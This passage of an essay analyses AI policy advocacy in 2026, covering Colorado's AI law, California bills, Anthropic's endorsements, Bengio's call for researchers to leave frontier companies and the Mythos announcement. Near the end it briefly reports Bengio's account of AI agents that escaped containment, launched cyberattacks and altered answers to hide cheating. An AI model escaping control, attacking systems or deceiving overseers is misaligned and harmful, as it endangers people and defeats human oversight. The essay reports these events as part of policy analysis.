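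Colorado's 2024 AI Act fared worse. It regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place at a school, and created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. No frontier developer appears to have endorsed it. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on April 27, 2026, two months before it was due to take effect.

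Polis signed a replacement on May 14. It dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining rules mostly cover transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence an important decision. They take effect in January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

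In Colorado, advocates won a law without industry support, then lost much of it before it applied. But a frontier developer might not have been the ally they needed. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the replacement law as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of more regulation and people who feared costs for any company with employees or customers in the state. Many of those companies use AI without building it. OpenAI's assurance that it could comply would not have addressed an employer's worry about its own hiring software.

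The same caution applies to a more recent win, SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The state's labor federation sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Unions didn't need a frontier developer to win, but the law's costs fall mainly on employers.

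These cases show that AI laws don't always need a developer's support. That support may still matter when a rule would mainly burden frontier developers, because few others can credibly say that compliance is possible. Even then, advocates have had substitutes. The EU adopted binding duties that OpenAI had lobbied against, and before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Newsom's expert group had given him a reason to sign it.

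### How readily a safety-focused developer helps

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI, Google and Meta took no public position, which is the best evidence that a safety-focused company is a more willing ally. Other companies' leaders have also readily supported weaker alternatives. While Newsom was considering the 2026 bills, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach favoring self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale.

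But the endorsement of such a willing company is weaker evidence that a bill is workable, though it can still give a governor political cover. A company willing to endorse a law may also not accept a strict one. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 was weaker on several points than a bill already before Congress. Advocates who treat their ally's position as the most the industry can bear may ask for too little.

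### What such an ally costs

On October 8, 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded researchers to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the view that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that it must beat its rivals because only it would use the technology morally.

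His letter is also a criticism of the seat-at-the-table argument. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it". If years at the table have not produced adequate rules, the race has started before the promised benefit arrived. Rules might have been weaker still without Anthropic, and the state laws give that view some support, mainly through the Illinois audit. But those laws are far from the controls Bengio wants.

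Bengio concedes that employees of frontier companies have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in where they work, because he is recruiting for LawZero, his Montreal nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, so researchers can do technical work on AI there without joining the commercial race.

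Anthropic's defenders can respond that if cautious people leave, less cautious people will replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught in this dilemma. He left anyway, to join the independent evaluator METR. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to underinvest in safety, and that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed to restrain themselves together. If he is right, a safety-focused developer can't slow the race alone and needs the government to act.

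The disagreement is therefore about how much such a developer speeds up its rivals compared with how much it improves the rules for all of them. Nobody has measured either effect. Advocates who think another company would have built equally capable models a few months later will see little harm in such a developer building them first. Those who think Anthropic's progress drives OpenAI and Google to move faster will consider the harm too large for a few endorsements to justify.

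### Why a second such developer would add less

Advocates may gain little from a second safety-focused developer, even if they benefit from having one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer's endorsement raises a bill's chance of passing from 60 to 80 percent, that further endorsements add nothing, and that each safety-focused developer independently has a 70 percent chance of endorsing.

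| Safety-focused developers | Chance that at least one endorses | Increase in the bill's chance over having one fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 14 percentage points |
| 2 | 91% | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 97.3% | 1.3 points |

The gains would shrink even faster if the companies held the same views and so usually endorsed the same bills. Each new developer would compete for chips, researchers and customers, so the downside of adding one might not shrink at all.

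A second ally could still give sponsors more bargaining power. A developer that knows it is the only possible endorser can hold out for concessions, but if there are two, sponsors can turn to the other. The second company doesn't need to be safety-focused, though, and in Illinois it was OpenAI.

Anthropic already exists, so advocates working on a bill only have to decide how to deal with it. The value of adding another developer matters to people considering founding, funding or joining one. They can't credit the new company with benefits Anthropic has already provided, and should weigh its smaller contribution against the extra competition it would create.

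### What the Mythos announcement changed

A developer can also influence policy by revealing what its models can do, without endorsing anything. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access because of the model's hacking ability. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate beginning with that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials.

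In March the White House called for preempting state AI safety rules, and the technology industry praised the proposal (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026). By early May, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett was describing a possible order under which companies would release models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). Positions also shifted in Congress, where Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos's abilities had motivated her to join him.

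Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, but The Week's *The White House's policy pivot* lists Mythos as the first of three causes. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for government use had been in the works before Mythos. The Mythos announcement may therefore have sped up a change that some officials already wanted.

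The resulting policy was also much milder than Hassett's comparison with drug approval suggested. Trump's executive order set up a voluntary program in which developers can give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The title of CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reflects how little the order demanded. The export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June went much further, but Bullock considers them evidence that the government lacked suitable powers and had to improvise. The Mythos announcement changed what officials were willing to consider, but Congress still hadn't passed a binding law.

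Outside evaluators had already found the trend behind the announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. The later estimate means growth of nearly sixfold a year, up from nearly threefold. Both estimates were available before Mythos, but the White House was still trying to block state safety rules in March.

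AISI then tested Mythos itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Outsiders could therefore measure the model's abilities once they had access to it. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. But as Goldman notes, this testing depends largely on the companies' cooperation.

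Anthropic also held back its own product, which an evaluator couldn't do. Officials could dismiss a forecast as speculation, but a company's warning is more believable when it gives up revenue by limiting sales of its best model. However, Anthropic had created the danger it was warning about. Outsiders also might not have had to wait long for similar evidence from elsewhere, because within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also far exceeded AISI's February trend.

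Many independent experts have warned about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. But Mythos gave officials a working example, which a survey of opinions can't provide.

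Outside evaluators could probably have supplied the same technical evidence if the law had guaranteed them early access to models and let them publish their findings. They would also need money. Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand CAISI, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have authorized $100 million a year. With such a system, advocates would depend less on what developers choose to disclose. Benton doubts that the public will demand restraint while the frontier remains "invisible to everyone outside the companies".

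### Leverage that needs no model

Advocates' most lasting influence may come from drafting. Some transparency provisions in the Obernolte–Trahan draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock. SB 53's sponsors were only partly responsible for that text. The founders of the Transparency Coalition testified on AB 2013 and suggested ways to strengthen and clarify it. Legislators have little time to write technical definitions, so a tested text can spread to places where its sponsors have no lobbyists.

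Laws also need defending after they pass. In July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting AB 2013 against xAI's appeal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break large technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems. An organization needs lawyers to write such a brief, but it doesn't need the chips used to build frontier models. The appeals judges have not yet indicated whether the brief persuaded them.

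Public opinion can sway legislators whom the industry considers friends. TechNet named Irwin its legislator of the year in 2017, and her husband had been an executive at an Amazon subsidiary. But she wrote AB 2013, arguing that consumers' confidence in AI had not kept pace with companies' adoption of it. Public concern does little to help win specific provisions, though, because few voters have a view on who should audit a safety framework, and most rank other issues well above AI.

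Employees can reveal what their companies would rather keep private. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people working at frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated that summer's incidents, partly in response to the letter. Both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models, so the pause may not have hurt them much.

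This kind of leverage depends on people inside the companies, though not on the companies' approval. That complicates Bengio's advice, because a researcher who resigns publicly can draw attention to a danger, as Benton did, but can't report the next one from the inside. Legal protection would help those who stay. Bullock criticized the Obernolte–Trahan draft because it protected only employees who reported violations of federal law, and a company can create serious risks without breaking any law.

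Incidents give outsiders an audience they could not otherwise get. On September 23, 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). By his account, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave very similar speeches, so an academic with no frontier model had the same platform as the heads of two companies that build them. Newsom's orders to state agencies that autumn also followed the incidents. Advocates can't plan for when such incidents will happen, but they can have proposals ready.

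Elections also give advocates leverage, but there they depend most visibly on a developer's money. Public First may have made it safer to sponsor an AI bill, and its largest known donor is Anthropic. Unions and civil society groups can organize voters without that money.

Advocates can also refuse to endorse a proposal until its sponsors improve it. Bullock called the draft Obernolte–Trahan bill the best federal framework yet but opposed it because it would have overridden too many state laws. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would support it or stay neutral if it replaced only the three frontier AI laws. The version introduced in July explicitly left state child-safety laws in place. Labor and consumer groups had also objected, so Bullock can't claim sole credit, but the change went in the direction critics had demanded.

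The same method worked on Anthropic, which promised to revise its draft bill within three days of the leak. The method works only on people who want advocates' approval. xAI, which is fighting both AB 2013 and Colorado's law in court, has shown little sign of wanting it.
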